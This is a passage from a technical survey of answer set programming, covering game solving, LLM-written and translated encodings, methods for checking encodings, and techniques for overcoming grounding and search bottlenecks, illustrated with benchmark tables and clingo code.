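| Connect-4, 5 × 5 | 21 | 219 | timeout | 628 |
| Connect-4, 6 × 6 | 19 | 649 | timeout | timeout |
| Breakthrough, 4 × 4 | 25 | 66 | timeout | 106 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 3 | 17 | 593 | timeout | 18 |

On the two larger Connect-4 boards, CAQE showed only that the first player cannot force a win within the stated number of moves, so the first player might still be able to force a win in more moves. The minimax programs used Prolog to work out legal moves, so a program written for one particular game could be much faster. The results support using quantified ASP for small games and endgames whose rules are given at short notice, but they don't support replacing a dedicated Connect-4 solver.

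### Adding chance

*An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games*, by He and Thielscher, extends the method to games with dice or other random events. Their language adds a third quantifier, for chance, and the solver returns a probability instead of yes or no. It takes the maximum over x's moves, the minimum over o's moves and the weighted average over random events. For example, if x can choose between a move that wins in two of three equally likely events and a move that wins in only one, the solver returns 2/3.

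The program represents a random choice among legal moves as a series of true-or-false events. With three moves, it picks the third with probability 1/3. Otherwise it picks the second with probability 1/2, so the second move's overall probability is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The first move has the remaining 1/3. The program has to count the legal moves at each step because these probabilities depend on their number.

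In one test, each mark in tic-tac-toe had a 20% chance of becoming the opponent's. The first player can then win with a probability of at most 42.2%. The new method took nine seconds to establish this, compared with 23 for a forward search that stored positions. On a 4 × 4 board, both exceeded the 20-minute limit. The forward search was much faster on a version of the stick game with 100 sticks, taking seven seconds compared with 290 for the new method. That game has few distinct positions, but its formula has more than a million clauses.

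### Checking other strategic properties

*Coalition logic* can express more about what players can achieve than "player x can force a win within n moves". It has an operator for "this group of players can ensure that the next position satisfies a condition". The 2025 paper by He and colleagues translates formulas of this logic into quantified ASP. One such formula describes a threatening move, after which the opponent has at most one reply that avoids a forced loss. Opening in a corner is such a move in tic-tac-toe, since only a reply in the centre avoids a forced loss. The paper's timings cover only forced wins, so they do not show how the method performs on other formulas.

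More expressive logics are harder to check. He, in *Automatically Verifying and Repairing General Game Descriptions*, gives the complexity for games described by rules:

| Logic | Example of a property | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic with "next" | Every game ends within n moves | co-NP-complete |
| Coalition logic | x can force a win within n moves | PSPACE-complete |
| Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) | x can eventually force a win | EXPTIME-complete |
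| Epistemic strategy logic | A pure Nash equilibrium exists | EXPSPACE-complete |

Ordinary ASP is enough for the first logic because a single course of play can serve as a counterexample. The last two classes allow exponential time and exponential memory. Existing checkers for ATL first build every position of the game. He also describes an ASP method for repairing faulty game rules. It looks for the smallest change to the rules for legal moves and next positions that makes the game satisfy requirements written in the first logic, such as that the game always ends.

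The quantified encodings described here cannot handle games with hidden information, such as poker, because a player's move may depend only on what that player has seen. ASP can still generate a player's *information set*, which is the set of histories that fit the player's observations. In *Evaluating Reactive Answer Set Solving for General Game Playing*, Cerexhe, Sabuncu and Thielscher sampled from these sets using a solver that accepts new information while it runs. A game-playing program can then base its decisions on the sampled histories.

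## Producing an encoding by translator or language model, and checking it

A programmer can write an encoding by hand, generate it from a problem stated in a formal language, or have a language model write it from a natural-language description.

| Method | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | None, apart from theorems about any template the programmer follows | A forgotten rule, or a time index that is off by one |
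| Translator | The answer sets match the formal description, if the translator is correct | The description is wrong, or it uses a feature the translator does not support |
| Language model | None | The program runs but states a different problem |

Programs written by language models can be more accurate than handwritten ones. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026), a handwritten reference program of 57 rules answered 77.5% of questions about photographs correctly, while programs written by three language models averaged between 92.8% and 98.8%.

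Translators exist for planning problems in PDDL (plasp), for the action language C+ (Cplus2ASP) and for the rules of games (Thielscher's method). They prevent mistakes in writing the ASP rules but preserve any mistakes in the source. If a PDDL action moves a robot from the hall to the kitchen but doesn't delete the fact that the robot is in the hall, the translated program places the robot in both rooms.

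### What a translation can prove

A recent translation concerns *agent harnesses*, the software that gives a language model tools, carries out its tool calls and enforces rules about them. Some harnesses load and unload tools while the agent is working, so the available actions change during a plan. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) models this by dividing a domain into modules. Each module contains fluents, actions and laws, along with the values its own fluents may take when the harness loads it. Loading and unloading are also actions.

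One of Ji's examples is a plugin for DeepSeek Harness that stops the agent from overwriting a file until it has read the current version. After the harness loads the plugin, writes fail until the agent reads the file. If another program changes the file, the agent has to read it again. Unloading the plugin lifts the restriction. Reloading it starts a new record, so the agent must read the file once more.

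Ji proves that the answer sets of the translated program correspond exactly to the possible executions of a given length. The solver computes the resulting states if the programmer supplies the actions, and finds plans if the actions are left open. Modules do not raise the complexity class of planning.

Inertia is easy to mistranslate. In Ji's causal language, a fluent that is true before and after an action counts as having a cause. The ASP version puts `not not` in front of this condition so that the solver can test the fluent's new value without first deriving it. Deleting the double negation to simplify the rule would make it circular, like `p :- p`, and no fluent could keep its value by inertia.

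Ji also compared the models with recorded runs of DeepSeek Harness, Pi and OpenHands. The ASP programs correctly predicted all 76 recorded operations, of which the harnesses carried out 61 and refused 15. Ji points out that formal checks cannot establish that the laws match the software. The solver took about 195 seconds to find a plan to load, use and unload 64 tools in a fixed order, and with 128 tools it timed out after 20 minutes.

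### Language models as programmers

Language models can now write correct ASP programs for many problems if they can run the solver while they work. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 128 problems, including the blocks world, the Towers of Hanoi and the game of Nim. The agent wrote Python code that called clingo, looked at the errors and answer sets, and revised its program. A separate script, which the agent could not see, then checked the solution.

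Higuera Ruiz and colleagues gave nine models an empty file, access to clingo and one hour to write a program that answers questions about images or videos. They scored each program on 200 unseen questions. In *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025), Schrader, Lange and colleagues had smaller models translate logic puzzles clue by clue. They trained the models on statements that had passed a solver check. They also tested a search in which the model writes several versions of each statement and the solver helps pick one.

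| Task | Model | Number tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, planning, scheduling | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 128 problems, 2–3 runs each | 100% |
| Questions about photographs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 200 questions, 3 runs | 98.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | same | 97.5% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | same | 92.8% |
| | GPT-5 | same | 41.8% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | same | 0% |
| Logic puzzles | Llama-3.3 70B | 74 puzzles | 31.1% |
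| | Llama-3.3 70B, trained | same | 55.4% |
| | Llama-3.3 70B, trained, with search | same, 5 runs | 66.8% |

The perfect score calls for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had helped write the benchmark. It is also little evidence of performance on large instances, since every problem had to be solvable within 20 seconds. Results also depended on how the model used the solver. On the ten hardest problems, it succeeded in all 30 runs when it could write Python freely, but in only 27 when it had to edit the program one rule at a time.

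GPT-5 did badly on photographs because its programs derived no answer for most questions. Supplying a handwritten program for another set of questions as an example made GPT-5's results worse, while the results of the other three leading models changed little. The Llama results are mainly evidence that solver feedback helps, since that model dates from 2024. Newer models have since come out, so the figures probably understate what is possible at the end of 2026.

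### Syntax errors and programs that state the wrong problem

A solver can report a missing bracket, but it cannot detect that a program requires "exactly one" where the programmer meant "at least one". *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports that letting the model revise its programs using solver feedback reduced the number with syntax errors from 360 to 18. Most of the remaining faulty programs had either no answer set or wrong ones. The number with wrong ones rose slightly, probably because syntax errors had been hiding other faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern in tests by Higuera Ruiz and colleagues. None of its errors came from unreadable programs, but 0.2% of questions got no answer and 2.3% got a wrong one.

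A program with no answer sets is harder to repair than one with wrong answer sets, because the result "unsatisfiable" does not point to any rule, whereas the model can at least compare a wrong answer set with the problem description. For programs with no answer sets, *LLMs as ASP Programmers* suggests giving the model an *unsatisfiable core*, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together.

Repair loops differ in what they send back to the model. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses prompts that contain either the solver's syntax error or both the wrong answer and the right one. The second kind works only if someone knows the right answer. *CVE2AP* (2026), which writes PDDL descriptions of attacks on computer networks, allows three retries based on messages from a planner. The system checks only syntax and whether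 a plan exists, because existing methods for judging meaning do not locate the fault. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) corrects each PDDL action separately, then has several model agents discuss why planning with the complete domain failed.

A repair loop that stops as soon as a plan exists can make a program worse. If a problem has no plan because a bridge is closed, deleting the constraint about the bridge can produce a plan that crosses it anyway. Repair can also fail to fix a program that returns nothing. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) reports that some rules in Datalog, a related logic language, had correct syntax and types but returned nothing, and that the model had trouble correcting them even after several attempts.

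Counting answer sets gives a model more useful feedback. A puzzle that matches four dogs, four owners and four walking times has (4!)² = 576 possible assignments before any clues are applied. Schrader and colleagues require the first part of the program to have exactly this many answer sets. Adding a clue cannot raise the number, and the finished program should have one answer set. Checking the count catches a clue that contradicts the others, but it can miss a mistranslated clue that still leaves exactly one answer set.

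### Pairing a model with a planner

It is safer to let the model supply only data. In *DUPLEX* (2026), a language model extracts objects and facts from an instruction, and a fixed script inserts them into PDDL templates for the planner Fast Downward. The script always produces correct syntax, but the planner finds no plan if the model leaves out a necessary fact.

In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) divide the work similarly, using ASP. A language model turns short stories into facts, a program called ILASP learns general rules from questions with known answers, and clingo applies the rules to new stories. For example, the rules must express that a person who picks up a football carries it until they drop it.

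*CLMASP* (2024) combines a language model with ASP to plan a robot's tasks. The language model drafts a skeleton plan, and an ASP program containing the robot's action knowledge then refines it.

ASP can also guide machine learning that involves no language model. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses ASP rules to suggest actions, such as picking up a key that matches the colour of a door, to an agent that learns by trial and error. The rules only influence which actions the agent prefers, so the agent can still learn to act against a bad rule.

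It is unclear how much an ASP solver helps a current model that could plan by itself, and no study from 2026 seems to compare such a model planning directly with the same model using a solver. Schrader and colleagues' trained Llama model solved 66.8% of the logic puzzles with ASP and search, while a version trained to reason in words solved 59.5% without a solver. On a harder set of 274 puzzles, the figures were 23.7% and 21.9%. These models are old, and the task was not planning.

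If an agent needs just one plan, a plan proposed by a language model may be enough, provided a simulator can check it. The solver has a clearer advantage when the agent needs to know that no shorter plan exists, or that a plan works from every starting state, because testing a single run cannot prove either.

### Checking an encoding

The same checks apply whether a person, a translator or a model wrote the program. This encoding of the Towers of Hanoi has *d* disks, numbered from smallest to largest, and *n* moves:

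```
disk(1..d).  peg(a;b;c).
on(D,a,0) :- disk(D).
1 { move(D,P,T) : disk(D), peg(P) } 1 :- T = 1..n.
covered(D,T) :- on(D,P,T), on(E,P,T), E < D.
:- move(D,P,T), covered(D,T-1).
:- move(D,P,T), on(E,P,T-1), E <= D.
on(D,P,T) :- move(D,P,T).
on(D,P,T) :- on(D,P,T-1), not move(D,_,T), T = 1..n.  % inertia
:- on(D,P,n), P != c.
```

If the encoding omits the inertia rule, every disk that does not move vanishes. The goal test in the last line still passes because it only forbids disks on the wrong pegs. The program therefore produces a false one-move solution for any number of disks.

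The programmer should test the encoding on tiny instances with known answers. The Tower of Hanoi with d disks takes at least 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so the program should find a plan at that horizon and have no answer set at the one below it. A test with one disk does not reveal the fault, because that disk moves at every step and never needs inertia. With two disks, the faulty program finds a plan with one move instead of three.

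Small instances can also show that an encoding is correct. In one of Szeider's runs, the agent could not solve a four-disk variant of the puzzle, so it tested its rules on one to three disks. The rules worked there, so the agent kept the basic rules and made the search more efficient.

**List all answer sets.** The option `0` makes clingo do this.

| Disks | Moves | Answer sets, correct program | Answer sets, no inertia |
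|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 13 |

In the last row, one of the 13 answer sets contains the correct plan, so a programmer who looks only at the first answer set might see that one and miss the fault.

An independent simulator should check each plan by replaying its moves, using rules that the simulator's author took from the problem description rather than the encoding. In the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, for example, a plan consisting only of "disk 1 to peg c" fails because disk 2 is still on peg a. Ji used a separate checker to confirm all 140 executions that the solver found for generated test problems, with 12,756 steps in total.

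A simulator cannot check the claim that no plan exists. If the goal test were `:- disk(D), not on(D,c,n).`, the missing inertia rule would leave the program with no plan for two or more disks, and the simulator would have nothing to replay. Exhaustive search can check such a result on a small instance, and sometimes a simple argument is enough. In one of Ji's test families, each job needs its own workspace and there is one fewer workspace than jobs, so no plan can exist.

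A check on a reported equilibrium should test every deviation, using payoffs computed from the original game. With 20 players and two actions each, there are only 20 deviations to try. If a player in a Boolean game has too many alternatives to list, a SAT solver can search for a profitable one while the other players' choices stay fixed. For subgame perfection, the check has to cover every history.

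This test does not detect missing equilibria. The faulty charger program with `not dev(1)` returned only one of the game's three equilibria, and that one passes the test. The programmer can find such faults by checking every profile of a few small games and comparing the equilibria found with the solver's list.

**Prove invariants.** In the Towers of Hanoi, every disk should always be on exactly one peg. The induction method from the previous section can check this. For a horizon of 1, these lines replace the starting state and the goal test:

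```
1 { on(D,P,0) : peg(P) } 1 :- disk(D).
bad :- disk(D), not 1 { on(D,P,1) : peg(P) } 1.
:- not bad.
```

With two disks, the correct program has no answer set, which proves the induction step. Without inertia, the program has 24, one for each legal move from each position. The proof covers plans of any length, but only for the number of disks tested.

Theorem provers can remove that restriction for some programs. Lühne described a tool, anthem, that translates ASP rules into first-order logic. A prover can then show that two programs are *strongly equivalent*, meaning either can replace the other inside any larger program without changing its answer sets. In 2019 this worked only for programs without negation, so it could not handle programs with the inertia rule. For planning programs, a simpler check is to compare the answer sets of the old and new versions on small instances after each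 rewrite.

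## Finding out why a program does not scale, and what to do about it

An encoding that works on small instances can fail on larger ones in two ways. The grounder can run out of memory before the search begins, or the search can fail to finish even though the ground program is moderate in size. Some remedies for the first failure make the second worse, so the failure has to be diagnosed before a remedy is chosen.

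### Telling the two failures apart

Clingo's `--stats` option prints statistics about a run. These, together with memory use and clingo's ordinary messages, usually show which failure has occurred.

| Sign | Grounding is the problem | Search is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Last message before the run stalls | `Reading from ...` | `Solving...` |
| Memory use | Grows until the run fails | Roughly levels off |
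| `Time` | Mostly outside the `Solving` part | Mostly inside it |
| `Rules` and `Atoms` | Many millions | Moderate |
| `Choices` and `Conflicts` | Few or none | Keep rising |

If the operating system kills clingo during grounding, no statistics appear, and the programmer has to shrink the instance until a run finishes.

A timeout alone does not show that the search is hard. Beiser, Woltran and Hecher (2025), in *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics*, ran clingo on 1,000 instances that are hard to ground, with limits of 30 minutes and 10 GB. Clingo solved 218, ran out of memory on 169 and ran out of time on 613.

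To find the rule responsible, the programmer can count the lines of the ground program at several instance sizes:

```
gringo -t encoding.lp instance.lp | wc -l
```

If doubling the number of objects multiplies the number of ground rules by about 8, the largest rule probably has three variables that range over those objects. A factor of 32 suggests five. Deleting constraints one at a time then shows how many ground rules each contributes. Deleting other rules is less reliable, because the grounder may also drop every rule that depends on the atoms the deleted rules derive.

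Sometimes memory grows without limit even on a tiny instance. *On the Foundations of Grounding in Answer Set Programming* (2021) points out that the full set of rule instances can be infinite, and that this is not uncommon. In planning, a likely cause is a missing bound on time. The rule `at(X,L,T+1) :- at(X,L,T), not moved(X,T)` produces times 1, 2, 3 and so on forever unless its body includes a bound such as `T < n`.

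### Splitting an action with five parameters

Suppose a robot uses a vehicle to carry a package from one place to another, and there are 20 each of robots, vehicles, packages and places. The action `carry(R,P,V,F,L)` then has 20⁵ = 3,200,000 instances per step, or 96,000,000 over 30 steps. Each rule about its preconditions or effects can add as many again.

The programmer can avoid this by choosing each parameter separately:

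```
kind(robot;package;vehicle;from;to).
{ carry(T) } :- T = 0..n-1.
1 { pick(K,X,T) : option(K,X) } 1 :- carry(T), kind(K).

moved(X,T) :- pick(K,X,T), K != from, K != to.
:- moved(X,T), pick(from,F,T), not at(X,F,T).
at(X,L,T+1) :- moved(X,T), pick(to,L,T).
at(X,L,T+1) :- at(X,L,T), T < n, not moved(X,T).
:- pick(package,P,T), pick(vehicle,V,T), too_heavy(P,V).
```

The facts `option(K,X)` list the 20 possible values of each parameter, so there are 100 `pick` atoms per step. Together, the rules have at most 4,066 ground instances per step, or about 122,000 over 30 steps.

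The split version is correct only if it meets three conditions.

**Every parameter must have exactly one value.** If the programmer forgets the lower bound in the third line, the solver can leave `from` without a value. The constraint on starting places then never applies, so a robot can carry a package that is somewhere else.

**Other rules reconnect the parameters.** Most requirements involve only two or three parameters, which keeps their rules small. Suppose, however, that 5,000 facts of the form `licence(R,P,V,F,L)` list the permitted combinations. A constraint that forbids all the others would have almost 3.2 million instances per step. It is better to derive permission from the facts:

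```
permitted(T) :- licence(R,P,V,F,L), pick(robot,R,T),
                pick(package,P,T), pick(vehicle,V,T),
                pick(from,F,T), pick(to,L,T).
:- carry(T), not permitted(T).
```

The first rule has only 5,000 instances per step, one for each fact.

**Only one such action occurs per step.** If two occurred together, with two packages and two destinations, the atoms would not record which package goes where, and the effect rule would put both packages in both places. To let robots work in parallel, the programmer can add the robot's name to each choice. The other four parameters then need 4 × 20 × 20 = 1,600 atoms per step, and the programmer must add constraints to stop two robots from taking the same package or vehicle.

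Some parameters don't have to be chosen. The starting place is the robot's current location, so a rule can derive it, which leaves 80 choice atoms. Even without splitting, deriving the starting place would reduce the number of actions to 160,000 per step.

A smaller ground program does not guarantee a faster search. Forbidding parallel actions lengthens the horizon, and splitting an action into several atoms means the solver has to combine them. The programmer should therefore time the original and the smaller version on an instance that both can ground.

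### Rewriting rules into smaller joins

Any rule with many variables may allow a similar saving. In an example from Beiser and colleagues, a constraint forbids three connected edges in a row:

```
:- f(A,B), f(B,C), f(C,D).
```

On a dense graph with 100 vertices, it has up to 100 million instances. Three smaller rules express the same condition with at most 30,000:

```
tmp1(C) :- f(C,D).
tmp2(B) :- f(B,C), tmp1(C).
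:- f(A,B), tmp2(B).
```

In this version, `tmp1` and `tmp2` are ordinary derived atoms, so they add no new choices. It works because D matters only to C, so once the program has derived that C has an outgoing edge, the edge's endpoint is irrelevant.

The constraint `:- g(A,B), g(A,C), g(B,C)`, which forbids triangles, does not split this way because every variable shares an atom with every other. The tool lpopt finds possible splits automatically, and the grounder I-DLV uses the same ideas internally, so trying I-DLV is an easy first test. *Grounding Planning Tasks Using Tree Decompositions and Iterated Solving* (2023), cited in *Bypassing the ASP Bottleneck* (2024), addresses the related problem of grounding planning tasks.

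A programmer can also exploit an order among objects, which may save more. Semmelrock and Friedrich (2026), in *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem*, use a simplified industrial problem from Siemens. It consists of placing people's things in cabinets and the cabinets in rooms. One constraint requires higher-numbered things to be in the same or higher-numbered cabinets:

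```
:- in(C1,T1), in(C2,T2), C1 < C2, T1 > T2.
```

With 400 things and 80 cabinets, this constraint has 252,168,000 possible instances. The following rules do the same work with about 128,000:

```
above(C+1,T-1) :- in(C,T).
above(C+1,T)   :- above(C,T), C < 80.
above(C,T-1)   :- above(C,T), T > 1.
:- in(C,T), above(C,T).
```

The atom `above(C,T)` means that some cabinet numbered below C holds a thing numbered above T. The compact collision constraints for robots similarly avoid comparing pairs.

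### Leaving out objects

Another option is to ground the program with fewer objects. *Diminution* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three planning problems. For household robots, a language model drafted a skeleton plan, and the program kept only the objects relevant to that plan. In warehouses and grid worlds, robots could use only rows and columns that line up with the edges of shelves, obstacles and other relevant objects. The table gives averages for clingo, first with all objects and then with only the selected ones.

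| Problem | Ground program (MB) | Grounding time (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 464 → 40 | 144 → 14 | 62% → 5% |
| Warehouse robots | 538 → 6 | 57 → 2 | 41% → 5% |
| Grid world | 187 → 108 | 183 → 42 | 11% → 0% |

A run timed out when a single step took more than 30 seconds. The averages include the completed steps of runs that timed out, so they probably understate the savings.

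The method can remove every plan, so the full problem may still have a plan when the reduced program has no answer set. The tests do not show how often this happens, because Yang and colleagues generated instances that kept at least one solution. The reduced program can also return an invalid plan. If it leaves out a parked robot, for example, no constraint stops another robot from driving through it. Yang and colleagues call a selection *admissible* if every answer set of the reduced program extends to one of the full program. They prove that checking admissibility is coNP-hard, so it is more practical to replay each plan on the full problem.

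Leaving out actions is especially risky in games. If an encoding of the prisoner's dilemma omits "defect", mutual cooperation is the only profile left, and the program reports it as an equilibrium.

### Lazy grounding

*Lazy grounding* creates a rule's instances during the search, when the current assignment satisfies the rule's body. Alpha, the best-known system of this kind, repeatedly makes a choice, grounds the rules that now apply, and derives their consequences. Memory use then depends on the part of the problem that the search reaches.

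The drawback is a less informed search, because rule instances that have not been generated yet cannot prevent bad choices. On problems that are hard to search but easy to ground, Beiser and colleagues found that Alpha solved 183 of 1,640 instances, compared with 1,255 for clingo. Alpha did well on the cabinet problem, where good search hints let it configure about 2,100 things within an hour, while clingo reached 400 without hints. Alpha is therefore worth trying when the program is too large to ground and the programmer knows how to build a solution with few wrong choices.

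### Compiling rules into solver code

The system ProASP translates rules into *propagators*, code that draws a rule's inferences without storing its instances. For example, a constraint may forbid two robots from sharing a vertex. When the solver places one robot at a vertex, the compiled code rules out that vertex for all the others at the same time step. The ground program then no longer needs an instance of the constraint for every pair of robots.

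*Blending Grounding and Compilation for Efficient ASP Solving* (Dodaro, Mazzotta and Ricca, 2024) extends ProASP so that users can compile some rules and ground the rest. Each run had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory. The table shows the number of instances solved, including instances of two planning problems: the Towers of Hanoi and Visit All, in which an agent has to visit cells of a grid.

| Problem | clingo | ProASP, all grounded | ProASP, constraints compiled | ProASP, all compiled |
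|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi (60) | 59 | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| Visit All (100) | 62 | 80 | 63 | 43 |
| Stable marriage (314) | 209 | 207 | 236 | 240 |
| Packing (50) | 0 | 0 | 48 | 19 |
| All 14 problems (2,366) | 1,179 | 1,480 | 1,615 | 1,403 |

Compilation helped with packing and stable marriage, but not with the two planning problems, and compiling everything did worse than clingo on both of those. The "constraints" column refers only to constraints without sums or counts.

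Dodaro and colleagues decided what to compile by running each version on eight sample instances per problem, two from each quarter of the size range. This method came close to always making the best choice.

ProASP accepts only programs that are tight after grounding, so it cannot handle the static law about machines that power each other if their network contains loops. Compilation-based systems also have to generate all the necessary atoms before the search (Cuteri, Mazzotta and Ricca, 2025), so compilation alone does not help with the 96 million `carry` atoms, and the programmer still has to split the action.

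### Body-decoupled and hybrid grounding

Besin, Hecher and Woltran introduced *body-decoupled grounding* in 2022. It grounds each atom in a rule's body separately and leaves the solver to check how the atoms fit together. For the triangle constraint on 100 vertices, ordinary grounding can produce a million instances, while the size formula that Beiser and colleagues give for the new method yields 30,602.

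The method works in three steps:

1. Ground `g(A,B)`, `g(A,C)` and `g(B,C)` separately, with at most 10,000 instances each.
2. Let the solver pick a vertex for each of A, B and C.
3. Use saturation to require that no such pick forms a triangle, just as the program for Boolean games requires that no deviation helps a player.

The method makes the ground program smaller but gives the solver more work. Semmelrock and Friedrich applied it to the ordering constraint in the cabinet problem, using a system called newground. The system solved the instance with 50 things but timed out during the search on the instance with 100.

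The savings depend on the number of arguments in the rule's atoms. If the largest atom has *a* arguments and each can take *n* values, the grounding grows roughly as nᵃ for constraints. For rules that derive atoms, it grows as n²ᵃ if the program is tight and up to n³ᵃ otherwise. An action atom with five objects and a time step has six arguments, so this method also works better after splitting the action.

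*Hybrid grounding* uses body-decoupled grounding for some rules and ordinary grounding for the rest. The programmer had to choose the method for each rule in the 2024 version, but Newground3, the 2025 version, chooses automatically. It first looks for a way to split a rule into smaller joins, then estimates the size of the ground program under each method. The estimate has to take the data into account. For example, if the graph is a simple path, ordinary grounding produces no instances of the triangle constraint, while body-decoupled grounding produces a program no smaller than usual.

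On 1,000 hard-to-ground instances, newground3 solved 566 with clingo's grounder and 710 with I-DLV, compared with 218 and 281 for those grounders alone. On 8,509 instances from the 2014 ASP competition, it solved about 30 fewer than either grounder alone. The hard-to-ground instances were all random graphs, many of them dense, so the large gains do not show that newground3 would help with planning or games.

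### Keeping large numbers out of the grounding

Times, distances and fuel levels can make a ground program too large even when there are few objects. Suppose 100 trains each cross 50 sections of track and the timetable is accurate to the second. A program with one atom for each train, section and second of the day has 432 million atoms.

Constraint extensions replace these atoms with integer variables that the grounder does not expand. clingo[DL] handles *difference constraints*, which limit the difference between two variables. Two rules are enough to keep trains apart:

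```
1 { first(A,B,S) ; first(B,A,S) } 1 :-
    uses(A,S), uses(B,S), A < B.
&diff { leave(A,S) - enter(B,S) } <= -60 :- first(A,B,S).
```

The solver chooses which train goes first, and the second rule makes the other wait at least 60 seconds after the first has left. The program needs only 10,000 time variables, two for each train and section, whether times are in minutes or milliseconds. The number of ordering choices still grows with the square of the number of trains, up to 247,500 in this example.

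If the chosen order puts train a before b, b before c, and c before a on the same section, no times can satisfy it, so clingo[DL] adds a nogood that excludes the combination.

*Train Scheduling with Hybrid Answer Set Programming* (Abels, Jordi and colleagues, 2021) applies clingo[DL] to real Swiss train scheduling problems that combine routing, timing and optimisation. The task is close to multi-agent planning, with one central planner for all the trains.

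Difference constraints cannot express that the total fuel used by five vehicles must stay below a limit. For such sums, clingcon and the system in *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) offer linear constraints over integers. The grounder still creates the names of the integer variables, such as `c(a,b)`, so names with many arguments can again make the ground program too large. Moving an encoding between these systems also requires care, since two programs can have the same solutions under one semantics and different ones under another, as *Bound-Founded Semantics for Answer Set Programming with Difference Constraints* (2026) shows.

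### Removing symmetry from a hard search

If grounding finishes quickly but the number of conflicts keeps rising, the solver may be refuting the same idea many times under different names. The suitcase problem has six shortest plans, which differ only in how they interleave the actions for the two latches. If `for(A,L)` records which latch an action concerns, one constraint leaves a single plan:

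```
:- occ(A,T), occ(B,T+1), for(A,2), for(B,1).
```

The constraint forbids an action for latch 2 immediately before one for latch 1. Every plan it rules out has an equivalent that remains, because swapping two such actions gives the same result. Allowing parallel actions in a step has a similar effect. Dimopoulos and colleagues show how two plans that differ only in the order of their last two actions become one answer set.

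The symmetry constraint becomes wrong if someone later requires latch 2 to be up before the agent opens latch 1. Three of the six plans meet that requirement, but the constraint removes all three. Each symmetry constraint therefore needs to be rechecked whenever the problem changes.

Identical objects cause more symmetry. Ten identical packages can occupy ten shelves, one per shelf, in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. If the packages' identities do not matter, it is best to record only how many are on each shelf. Otherwise, a constraint can put package 1 on the lowest-numbered shelf, package 2 on the next, and so on. This is safe only if the packages are interchangeable in every respect, including where they start.

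Symmetry constraints can also cause a grounding problem. The ordering constraint for cabinets rules out many equivalent arrangements, but its original form has 252 million ground instances.

### Proofs and optimisation

To show that a 30-step plan is the shortest, the solver must prove that no plan with 29 or fewer steps exists. Search hints help little with such proofs, but a lower bound that follows from the problem can save much of the work. The suitcase agent has to fetch two keys and open two latches, so the solver can skip horizons 0 to 3.

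The programmer can also add constraints that follow from the rules but take the solver a long time to discover. If an agent can deliver at most one package per step, the number of undelivered packages must never exceed the number of steps left:

```
:- T = 0..n,
   #count { P : package(P), not delivered(P,T) } > n-T.
```

This discards a hopeless plan early instead of waiting for the goal test at the end.

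Optimisation involves both finding a good solution and proving that it is the best. clingo prints each better solution as it finds it. If the last one appeared 20 seconds into an hour-long run, the solver spent the rest of the hour looking for a better one or proving that none exists. An agent that does not need the proof can use the plan after 20 seconds. The option `--opt-strategy=usc` raises a lower bound on the value being minimised. If the best plan so far has a value of 105 and the lower bound is 100, more searching can reduce the value by at most 5.

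Several priority levels make optimisation harder because the solver has to finish each level before starting the next. Beiser, Hecher and colleagues (2026) report in *ASPaeroFlow* that a five-level objective severely slowed exact methods for managing air traffic, and they used decomposition instead.

### Decomposition

The simplest form of decomposition adds the problem's objects in batches and keeps earlier decisions fixed. On the cabinet problem, Semmelrock and Friedrich added one person's ten things at a time, which raised the number of things clingo could handle within an hour from 400 to 2,850. Grounding still took about 97% of the time. They then added conditions to the choice rules so that the grounder drops choices that conflict with earlier placements. With this and batches of five people, clingo reached 6,200 things, and its search took 1.5% of the time. ProASP reached 5,900 in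 batches. Real systems, however, can contain more than 30,000 modules. The tests also assumed that no earlier placement had to change.

ASPaeroFlow instead starts with a complete but faulty solution and repairs it piece by piece. Air traffic controllers can handle only a limited number of flights in each sector of airspace. To remove an overload, the planner can delay a flight, change its route or split a sector between two teams. ASPaeroFlow repeats four steps:

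1. Find the earliest overloaded sector.
2. Select two of its flights, with delays of up to five time steps and three routes each, and two ways to divide the sector.
3. Let clingo find the best combination.
4. Keep the result if it reduces the total overload. Otherwise, allow longer delays and eventually consider only one flight.

Each flight has 6 × 3 = 18 options in the first round, so with two flights and two sector divisions, clingo chooses among 18² × 2 = 648 combinations. For 1,000 flights at once, the flight options alone would give 18¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Allowing more than two flights or two sector divisions per round made solving much slower.

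Beiser and colleagues tested 1,889 instances with limits of 30 minutes and 35 GB. The small instances have 10 to 100 flights and the large ones 1,000 to 31,622. The table gives the number of instances in which no overload remained.

| Method | Small (200) | Large (1,680) | From earlier research (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ASP | 92 | 115 | 0 |
| Exact integer programming, no sector changes | 82 | 181 | 0 |
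| First come, first served, delays only | 200 | 1,272 | 9 |
| ASPaeroFlow, all measures together | 200 | 1,508 | 9 |
| ASPaeroFlow, sectors first, then flights | 200 | 1,525 | 9 |

The exact ASP program solved fewer than 168 of the large instances, even though 168 of them had no overload to begin with. ASPaeroFlow gains much of its advantage over the delay-only method from splitting sectors, which can also prevent later overloads, whereas a delay may cause new ones.

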